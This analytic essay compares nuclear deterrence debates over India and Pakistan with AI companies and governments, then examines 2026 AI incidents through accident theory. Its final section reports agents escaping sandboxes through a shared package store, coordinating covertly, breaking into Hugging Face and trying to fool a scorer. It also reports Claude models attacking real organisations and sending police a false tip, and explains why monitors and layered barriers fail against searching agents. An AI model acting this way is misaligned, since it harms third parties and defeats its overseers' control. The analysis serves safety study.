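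Pakistan made similar mistakes. Indian intelligence located planned sites for Pakistan's M-11 missiles by spotting military communications terminals nearby. At Sargodha, road crews gave away the missiles' location by building unusually wide turns outside special garages, as Soviet crews had done near their missile silos.

Waltz would reply that finding some missiles is not enough. If India had a 95% chance of destroying each of 30 hidden weapons (invented figures), its chance of destroying them all would be only about 21%. This assumes the chances are independent. If the same road design gave away every garage, one discovery could expose the whole force, as in a common-mode failure. Waltz predicted that neither country would attempt a disarming strike, and neither has. But Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, warn that Pakistan may doubt its weapons would survive,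 because Indian officials have shown interest in being able to destroy them. A government with such doubts may feel it has to use its weapons quickly or lose them.

### A missile fired by mistake

By 2001, Sagan had found several signs of trouble in how the two countries handled weapons and warnings. Just before Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998, intelligence officers told Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the test site. They may have misidentified a plane, or invented or exaggerated the threat to make him order the tests. In January 2001, the manager of an Indian factory accidentally touched the start button of a live anti-tank missile while showing it to the defence secretary, and the missile killed the official in charge of quality control.

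On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew more than 100 kilometres through Pakistani airspace in under four minutes and came down near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, the Indian Air Force announced that a court of inquiry had instead found that three officers had departed from standard operating procedures. The government dismissed them. In a later court case, the Air Force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to the launcher.

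This is close to the accident that Waltz thought states would take care to prevent. India had a strong incentive not to hit a nuclear-armed neighbour by mistake, but its crew left a cable connected and a missile hit Pakistan. The BrahMos was a conventional missile, and India may well guard its nuclear weapons more carefully. Still, the accident shows that a state's incentive to prevent accidents does not guarantee that its crews will take the necessary precautions.

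The accident fits Schelling's argument better. Pakistan's leaders had to decide how to respond, and they chose to protest and demand a joint investigation. But 2022 was a quiet year between the two countries, and a single missile did not look like the start of a war. The same accident during a crisis would have given Pakistani officers much more reason to think an attack had begun.

The official response also fits the pattern that Sagan found in American forces, where officials preferred to blame a faulty part or a person. India's defence minister promised a review of procedures, but the government has not published the full inquiry. Outsiders therefore can't tell why a crew could fire a live missile by mistake from a launcher on routine duty. Sagan noted in 2001 that neither country had a strong independent regulator to force its nuclear organizations to learn from errors.

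### May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it described as terrorist camps, some of them in Pakistan's Punjab province. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and both sides then attacked each other with drones and missiles. On 10 May, India struck several Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan attacked bases in India. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

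Optimists have a good case here too. The fighting lasted four days, neither army invaded, and there is no public evidence that either country prepared to use a nuclear weapon. India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, said afterwards that there was a lot of room between conventional fighting and nuclear use.

But India has gone much further since Kargil, when its aircraft stayed on its own side of the Line of Control. In 2019, it bombed a target in undisputed Pakistani territory, which Narang and Sagan say no nuclear power had done to another before. They wrote in 2022 that this was unlikely to be the last such attack. In 2025, India hit the air base at Sargodha and another near Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Sagan had warned in 2001 that Indian plans for conventional attacks on air bases could damage Pakistan's control over its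 nuclear weapons and make its leaders fear losing them. He thought Indian strategists were ignoring this danger.

Pakistan's signals were hard to read. On 10 May, its military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls nuclear weapons, but the defence minister denied any meeting was planned. This may have been a deliberate threat that left something to chance, intended partly for Washington, or just confusion. An Indian leader would have had to guess within hours which it was.

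The four days are therefore consistent with both theories. Leaders on both sides stopped well short of nuclear war, as Waltz would expect. But they seem to have become more willing to escalate after each crisis that ended safely, and neither side could know how close the next one would come to nuclear war.

### What does the absence of nuclear war prove?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so the world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the risk is p every year, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)⁷⁷. A common statistical convention is to reject any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. This leaves every value up to

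p = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 3.8%.

The table shows what different risks would imply.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 2% | 21% | 64% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 86% |
| 5% | 2% | 92% |

The 3.8% figure is an upper limit, and a risk close to zero fits the record even better. For India and Pakistan alone, the 28 years since their 1998 tests are consistent with any yearly risk up to about 10%.

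The record does favour the optimists somewhat. If an optimist puts the yearly risk at 0.01% and a pessimist at 1%, the record is about twice as likely under the optimist's estimate. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give the optimist about a 68% chance. Schelling argued similarly that a country that causes a crisis and escapes war has little reason to think the next one will be safer, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

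The calculation assumes that every year carries the same risk, although October 1962 was more dangerous than most whole years. If the risk varied, the limit applies to the average over the whole period and is little guide to the present. The calculation also treats the years as independent, but leaders may become more careful after a frightening crisis, or more reckless after surviving several. Finally, it uses a single figure for the whole world, even though the number of nuclear states has grown from two to nine and the number of possible pairs from one to 36, most of which are not enemies.

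Another problem is that only survivors can study the record. If a nuclear war would have killed nearly everyone, anyone alive to study it was bound to find that no such war had happened. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this. The problem matters much less for a limited nuclear war, which many people would have survived.

The record also can't show why there was no war. Narang and Sagan discuss four possible explanations: nuclear weapons themselves made leaders cautious, no crisis had high enough stakes, a moral taboo or a habit of non-use restrained governments, and few states had the weapons. These explanations have different implications for the future. For instance, if war was avoided largely because few states had nuclear weapons, the past 77 years would be a poor guide to a world where many more have them.

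Knopf adds that the theory with the better record is not necessarily the better guide to policy. A theory that predicted peace and was right in 49 of 50 crises would be very successful by the standards of political science, but a government deciding whether to rely on it would still have to consider the consequences of the one crisis in which peace failed.

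## Do AI companies and governments act as single strategic actors?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often treat companies and countries as single actors, as deterrence theorists treated nuclear states. They describe OpenAI, Google, the United States and China as each having one aim, usually to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), for example, discusses a race between leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China.

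Some of the contributors do consider the separate actors within a country. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of states and AI companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing military AI systems from civilian ones. They expect companies to join for commercial reasons, such as keeping access to lucrative markets. Their proposal separates a government from its companies, but it still treats each company as a unitary rational actor.

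Court testimony, leaks and public quarrels now provide some evidence about how accurate it is to treat AI companies and governments as single strategic actors. The witnesses and journalists did not use Allison's models, so applying the models to these events requires interpretation, and sometimes more than one model fits.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees protested, and Altman returned five days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

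Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman of betraying the company's original purpose. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and a respected AI scientist, confided his concerns to her. She said the directors saw a pattern in Altman's behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to their oversight. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

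Model I, which explains an action as the choice of one rational agent, requires a single ranking of outcomes. OpenAI did not have one, because the people in charge disagreed about whether its mission required the company to survive. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, executives told the directors after Altman's firing that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that this was not one of them.

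Model III, which explains an action as the result of bargaining among officials, fits the events much better. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo and sent it as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his leadership, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people involved. He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

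Murati, who became chief executive for a few days, had her own complaints about Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her testimony that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. Sutskever had thought the board should dismiss Altman, but he signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to save the company. Toner and McCauley had tried to remove Altman and lost their own positions, an outcome that no participant seems to have planned.

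Model II, which treats actions as the output of organizational routines, explains less because the board seems to have had few routines for such a case. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

This evidence is limited because Sutskever was recalling events from almost two years earlier, and lawyers for both Musk and OpenAI chose the questions. Model I could also explain how the crisis ended. If the company would collapse without Altman, a board that wanted it to survive had to take him back. But the same reasoning should have stopped the directors from firing him, unless they badly misjudged how the staff would react.

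### Safety researchers and their employers

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

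The researchers disagreed. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator brought in by OpenAI after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

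OpenAI's account fits Model I, since a company with secrets to protect has good reason to enforce its rules. The researchers describe something closer to Model III, in which people responsible for safety lost to people with other priorities. Under Model II, one part of the company may have assigned staff to work with outsiders while another enforced rules about what outsiders could learn. Both sides could then be honestly describing their own part of the company.

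OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't choose confidently between these explanations. The researchers' account would become more likely if the company turned out to have been more lenient with employees who shared equally sensitive information for reasons unrelated to safety.

The dismissals may also make OpenAI look more united than it is. The researchers feared that talk about their firing, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who stop objecting may still disagree, and leaders who hear fewer objections may learn less about what could go wrong.

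The disagreement extends beyond three people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety.

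People who talk to a reporter about their worries are probably more worried than the average employee, so Mills's sources don't show how common these views are. She also doesn't sort the opinions by job, so they can't be used to test Allison's saying that "where you stand depends on where you sit". The division isn't just between anxious staff and confident bosses. Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and the head of alignment at Anthropic, whose team works on making AI behave as intended, said development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

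A divided company can still act consistently. When Mills published her story, neither company had released the models in question. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so release decisions only partly show how much risk a company is taking. Someone who saw only the products on sale might conclude that each company was a single cautious actor.

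### Google DeepMind on its own progress

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seemed to give two answers about how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI systems that help build their successors were a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

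The contradiction is smaller than it looks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu's Financial Times interview never directly quotes him using the phrase "recursive self-improvement". The phrase was the newspaper's summary, and the interview gives no figure for the size of the effect. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after Google had released three more Gemini 4 models, so he may have had newer evidence.

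AI can also transform one part of a project without making the whole project much faster. If a task takes a share f of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the total time falls by

f × (1 − 1/k).

In 2025, an AI agent called AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which reduced training time by only about 1%. The formula implies that this part had taken up about 5% of the training time. If writing code took 30% of the time needed to build a new model, and AI made it three times as fast (both figures are invented), the total time would fall by 20%. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the total would fall by only 30%.

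Google's data on its own code have the same pattern. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. An engineer could truthfully say that AI had changed the work enormously even if a colleague measuring the whole process found little acceleration.

Model III can explain why the two answers emphasized different things. The October finding came from an assessment of whether AI research was becoming dangerously automated, so the lack of a large acceleration was good news. Kavukcuoglu had to show that heavy spending was paying off. The previous month, investors' worries about that spending had cut the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, by about half a trillion dollars in one day. But a perfectly unified company might also emphasize different facts to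 safety evaluators and investors. The two statements are therefore little evidence of a split inside Google, though they do show that one public statement is a poor guide to what a company believes.

### The case for treating a company as one actor

AI companies are much smaller than the governments Allison studied, and their founders often have great power over them. Krasner's argument that presidents can dominate their officials applies even more strongly to a chief executive, who faces no legislature or election.

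OpenAI's founders thought it mattered who was in control. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "felt aggressive", according to Ortutay and O'Brien. Altman said the founders did not think any one person should control AGI. He recalled that when they asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so his account is not neutral. Sutskever expected the person in charge of AGI to be someone skilled at gaining and using power, and compared the choice to one "between different politicians".

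Google's founders have reportedly pressed staff to compete harder. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, describes a memo in which Sergey Brin wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and recommended 60-hour weeks. It also repeats a report that Larry Page told people inside Google he would rather go bankrupt than lose. These stories are second-hand, but the company's spending is consistent with them. Alphabet expected to invest between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026, and in at least one quarter it spent more cash than it took in. An analyst who assumed that Google wanted to lead in AI and would pay almost anything for it would have predicted this spending well.

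Companies may also behave alike because they face the same commercial pressure. Seven leaders of OpenAI chose to leave and founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models. In 2026, both companies and Musk's own AI business were preparing to sell shares to the public. This similarity suggests that personalities and internal politics don't fully determine a company's path. Miles Brundage argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition pushes both companies and countries to cut corners on safety, whatever their leaders prefer.

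This helps explain why a company whose leaders and staff fear the pace of development might keep going anyway. If it slows down alone, a rival gains customers and investors while the danger remains. This explanation doesn't require any conflict inside the company. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group critical of both the safety and the race arguments, notes that the signatories recognized that market competition discourages companies from slowing down alone.

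Even the OpenAI crisis can support this view. The chief executive was out for five days, but the company then kept raising money and building larger models, and by May 2026 it was worth $852 billion. Apart from that one week, someone who ignored its internal politics would have been right about the company for the next two and a half years.

A company can behave consistently even if its members have different goals. Researchers may want more computing power for their experiments, sales staff may want better products and shareholders may want growth. All of them would support training a larger model. Treating the company as one actor works well for that decision because their interests align. It is less reliable when their interests conflict, for instance when a profitable model is ready for sale but safety staff don't trust it.

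### An American order with an unexpected result

The US government is much larger than any AI company, and its agencies have different legal powers. In June 2026, this led to an outcome that is hard to explain as one actor's plan.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Internet Governance Project, the order attributed American success in AI to the absence of burdensome regulation. It also asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The reviewers would include the director of the National Security Agency and cybersecurity officials. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized mandatory licensing of new models.

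Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, restricting access by foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

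For 18 days, a measure aimed at foreigners also kept Americans from using two of their own country's best AI models. Allison's Model II gives the most natural explanation, which is that an agency applied an established procedure to a situation nobody had designed it for. The Commerce Department used export control, which traditionally distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. American export rules had long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A laboratory that knows who its employees are can apply that distinction, but Anthropic served a huge number of users whose nationality it didn't know.

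A defender of Model I could reply that officials expected the suspension and accepted it to keep the models from foreign attackers. They might even have wanted to show Anthropic what the government could do. Internal documents could settle this. If they showed that officials had asked beforehand how Anthropic would check nationality and had planned for a complete shutdown, the single-actor explanation would be much stronger.

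The Internet Governance Project goes a little too far in claiming that the Commerce Department did exactly what the executive order had promised not to do. The order said only that one of its own sections did not authorize mandatory licensing, and it left the department's existing powers in place. But this reading makes the episode a better example of divided government, because the order and the department's action had different purposes and could both be lawful while giving companies contradictory expectations.

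The executive order is more ambiguous. Its praise for light regulation and its arrangements for reviewing models could be a compromise between officials who wanted speed and officials who feared cyberattacks, as Model III would suggest. They could also reflect the aims of a single president who wanted both rapid progress and a short advance warning of dangerous capabilities. These aims need not conflict much, since a voluntary, month-long review is only a modest delay.

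Another dispute has divided the government more openly. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law. A company or foreign government therefore cannot treat an order from one department as the settled choice of the United States. The rulings are not evidence that officials bargained with one another, however, because American courts are supposed to be independent of the Pentagon.

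Routines can also determine which AI the government can use. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Graylin writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for work at a high security level. He cites reports that the military planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude because newer models had not yet been certified. If the reports are right, a rival that judged American military strength by the best model in an American laboratory would have been judging it by a model the military was not using for those operations.

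Even so, the single-actor view partly fits American policy. Graylin, who opposes much of that policy, describes a long expansion of controls on technology for China, from advanced chips to the machines, software and chemicals used to make them. A Chinese official who assumed that Washington wanted to preserve its lead would usually have been right, but would have had more trouble predicting individual measures. For example, the government later allowed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that its controls had previously blocked.

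### Is China a single competitor?

Graylin himself makes the organizational argument about China, though not in Allison's terms. He says American officials tend to see Chinese AI as a state-directed project, when Chinese companies are competing fiercely to survive. For example, he writes that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before its models became famous in January 2025.

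His best evidence concerns open models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies have released many of them. An analyst using Model I might infer that China has a national strategy to make other countries depend on its technology. But according to Graylin, the companies had different reasons:

| Company | Reason for releasing open models |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | To bring customers to its cloud computing business |
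| DeepSeek | To attract talented researchers |
| MiniMax | To encourage developers to build on its models |

If this is right, the pattern came from uncoordinated commercial decisions. Reading it as national strategy would be a clear case of the mistake Allison warned about, in which an analyst invents a national purpose to explain an action. Graylin adds that the companies are also divided internally. Alibaba's staff have been debating whether to keep giving models away or to protect revenue.

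But Graylin concedes that the Chinese state can direct companies when it believes important national interests are at stake. It has pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. It also requires companies to get approval before buying H200s, even though the United States now permits the sales. Remarks by the US commerce secretary shortly before Graylin wrote suggested that China had not yet bought any. Companies short of computing power presumably wanted some, so national leaders seem to have overruled them, as Krasner would expect on an issue the leaders cared about.

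Graylin also doubts that China is racing toward AGI. He thinks the United States is pursuing a decisive breakthrough while China concentrates on spreading useful AI through factories, consumer products and poorer countries. Sales of cheap, practical models support his claim that China is concentrating on spreading AI. They are weaker evidence about its leaders' intentions, because a company can sell ordinary products while trying to build AGI, and a government can encourage both. Graylin also says that new Chinese models perform within a few percent of the leading American ones, which suggests that some developers in China are trying to reach the frontier.

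His background may also influence his view. He has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and he wants fewer export controls. His experience gives him unusual knowledge of Chinese companies, but he also has a reason to find them less threatening than American officials do.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. Kreps and colleagues did not impose one definition on the contributors to their collection, and they mention an article that identifies five separate AI races between the United States and China. China could be competing hard in one of these and paying little attention to another. Asking whether "China" is racing also obscures which Chinese organization is doing so. A company might be trying to build AGI while a city government wants jobs and a ministry wants reliable domestic chips.

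People find it surprisingly hard to stop thinking of countries as single players. Graylin argues that Chinese AI is not a monolith, but then compares the United States and China to two hunters in a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. If both hunt the stag together, they eat for a month. A hunter who chases hares alone eats for a week, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin uses the comparison to argue for cooperation on the most powerful AI systems.

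Taking a month as four weeks, and writing p for the chance that the other hunter cooperates, hunting the stag is the better choice when

4p > 1,

which means when p is more than 25%. Now suppose that a country can cooperate only if each of its four leading companies keeps to an agreement, and that each has an independent 70% chance of doing so. These figures are invented, but they show the difficulty. The chance that all four comply is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the other country should hunt hares even though every company is more likely than not to cooperate. If the government could force all four companies to comply, treating the country as one hunter would be reasonable again. Its control over the H200 purchases suggests that China's government has some of this power, at least when companies need its permission to import something they can't easily hide.

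### Which model suits which question?

An analyst should decide beforehand what each model would predict, as with Allison's historical cases. The table gives a starting point for several practical questions and lists evidence that should make the analyst reconsider.

| Question | Model to try first | Evidence against using it |
|---|---|---|
| Will a leading company keep training stronger models? | Model I, assuming that it wants to stay ahead | It stops for a long time while its rivals continue |
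| What will a new government order do in practice? | Model II | Officials quickly abandon an existing procedure that works against the order's purpose |
| Will a company release a model that some staff consider unsafe? | Model III | Release dates depend only on rivals' products, whoever holds the senior jobs |
| Will a country comply with an agreement on AI? | Model I if its leaders can enforce it, otherwise Models II and III | Companies comply without enforcement, or disobey despite it |

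Researchers could test these predictions on the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. If commercial competition drives release decisions, each company should become more willing to release its model when the other does. If routines matter more, OpenAI's new safety requirements should delay a release by roughly the time the tests take, even when a rival releases first. If the outcome depends on internal bargaining, a change in who runs safety or product development should change the decision even if the model and the market stay the same.

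Outsiders can see release dates and some staff changes, but they rarely see test schedules or arguments in meetings. Model I requires the least information, which gives them a reason to prefer it regardless of its accuracy. A company's public behaviour may fit the model for years while its employees argue about whether to continue. The OpenAI directors' decision in 2023 surprised outsiders partly because the relevant evidence was in a confidential 52-page memo.

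## Are AI incidents accidents of the organizations that run the models?

Outsiders seldom see how an AI company works internally, but an accident can lead it to publish its records. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described several cases in which their models had acted on other people's computer systems without permission. Organizational failings explain most of how these incidents began and why they lasted so long, but explain less well what the models did once they had the chance.

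Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of technology, applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even AI with narrow abilities often runs in opaque, tightly coupled networks and in competitive conditions, so a failure can spread before anyone notices it. Maas thought large cascading errors were inevitable, but that the theory could still help governments and companies make them rarer. He wrote before AI companies had agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. By 2026, the companies had adopted some of the language of accident research. For example, Anthropic promised a "blameless postmortem culture" in its first report on its own incidents.

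### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, which are sealed virtual computers, and left out the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and offline. But agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal store of software packages called Artifactory. Many agents used the same login.

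The agents repurposed this store to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July, they used it to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table follows OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in the store, then reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
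| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store and told its maker about the flaw |
| 7–8 July | Found new ways to exchange notes and reach the internet | Restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
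| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Investigated an alarm and linked it to Hugging Face |

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

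The warning of 27 June was the best chance to prevent all this. The staff who responded traced the alarm to ExploitGym and identified the improvised message board, but advised that the test could continue. When the store failed eight days later, the leaders of the response either did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. They closed the routes the agents had used, and the tests resumed. Like the nuclear commands Sagan studied, OpenAI had corrected specific faults but not the conditions behind them. Agents still shared one store, and many had tasks they could not solve.

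Those tasks mattered a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI also ran monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but by then OpenAI had studied the incident and improved its monitoring, so the system it had in July might have done worse.

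### Anthropic's open connection

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began searching its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organizations. Another search in August found a seventh, from January.

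All seven runs came from tests built by an outside partner, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Neither had checked the connection properly or watched the tests as they ran. The earliest case went unnoticed for about seven months, and the first two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

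The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognizing that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the harness being the software that surrounds a model in a test. Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real systems because the model believed they were part of the simulation. In September, after further experiments, it withdrew this explanation. It had rerun the Mythos 5 case from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence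 was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the model's reasoning as biased and its conduct as reckless, and admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

A British test supports the revised view. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. Nobody had left a connection open by mistake in this case, but the institute still played a part because it chose to give internet access to a model without its usual safeguards.

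### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's job was to come up with example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Submitting a tip is an obvious example task for a page that asks the public for information about a killing. The model should not have sent the tip, but the people who designed the exercise had made something like this likely.

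Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for the delay.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server or got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and described their real-world impact as minimal.

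Anthropic first defined its problem narrowly. In July it stopped its cybersecurity tests and searched their records, but the false tip came from a different kind of exercise. The company did not suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations until October. Leveson and her colleagues would probably approve of this remedy, because it removes a hazardous connection instead of adding another safeguard to it.

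### How far do complexity and coupling explain these events?

The Hugging Face case had the interactive complexity that Perrow described. OpenAI had separated its agents from the internet and from one another, but both kinds of separation depended on the package store. When the agents learned to misuse it, both failed together. This was a common-mode failure, like the one in 1961 when an overheated motor cut SAC's warning lines.

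Tight coupling is a poorer fit. The agents sometimes moved quickly. One found working logins for Hugging Face on 10 July, and by the next afternoon others were running commands on the company's servers. But the first notes had appeared about two months earlier, and OpenAI could have stopped the test at any moment, an option the operators at Three Mile Island did not have. Perrow would probably not have called this a system accident, because OpenAI's mistakes were avoidable. His theory fits Anthropic's cases even less well, since an open connection and a badly chosen exercise are simple faults.

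Accident theory also covers little about components that pursue aims. The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was not searching for other ways to release the water. Redundant barriers give less protection against a component that does search for ways past them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two barriers stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If an accident happens only when both barriers fail at random in the same attempt, it happens about once in a million attempts. But an agent that gets past the first barrier can keep its position and start on the second, so it needs about 1,000 attempts for each barrier, or 2,000 in all. A group of 1,000 agents that share everything they learn would need about two attempts each.

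OpenAI's technical report recommends multiple independent controls because agents "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite" of them. This is true only if getting past one control ends the attempt. In June, the agents took over the package store, but the test continued for another week. Much of an outer barrier's value against an opponent that searches for a way through comes from the alarm it raises, which is useless if nobody acts on it.

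Experiments by OpenAI and Anthropic help to separate the organization's contribution from the model's. OpenAI tested models on the same task under different conditions, and found that they could become over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they had the instructions and software of its public products. Anthropic compared different models under the same conditions, in a simulated test based on its incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Both the conditions and the model clearly matter, but the results can't be used to determine which matters more, because the companies tested different models on different tasks.

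The agents at OpenAI also made choices. METR found that they generally recognized that the attack was outside their task, yet more than 90% of those already active on the message board joined it. A few refused. METR thinks their main goal was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were worried about a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make.

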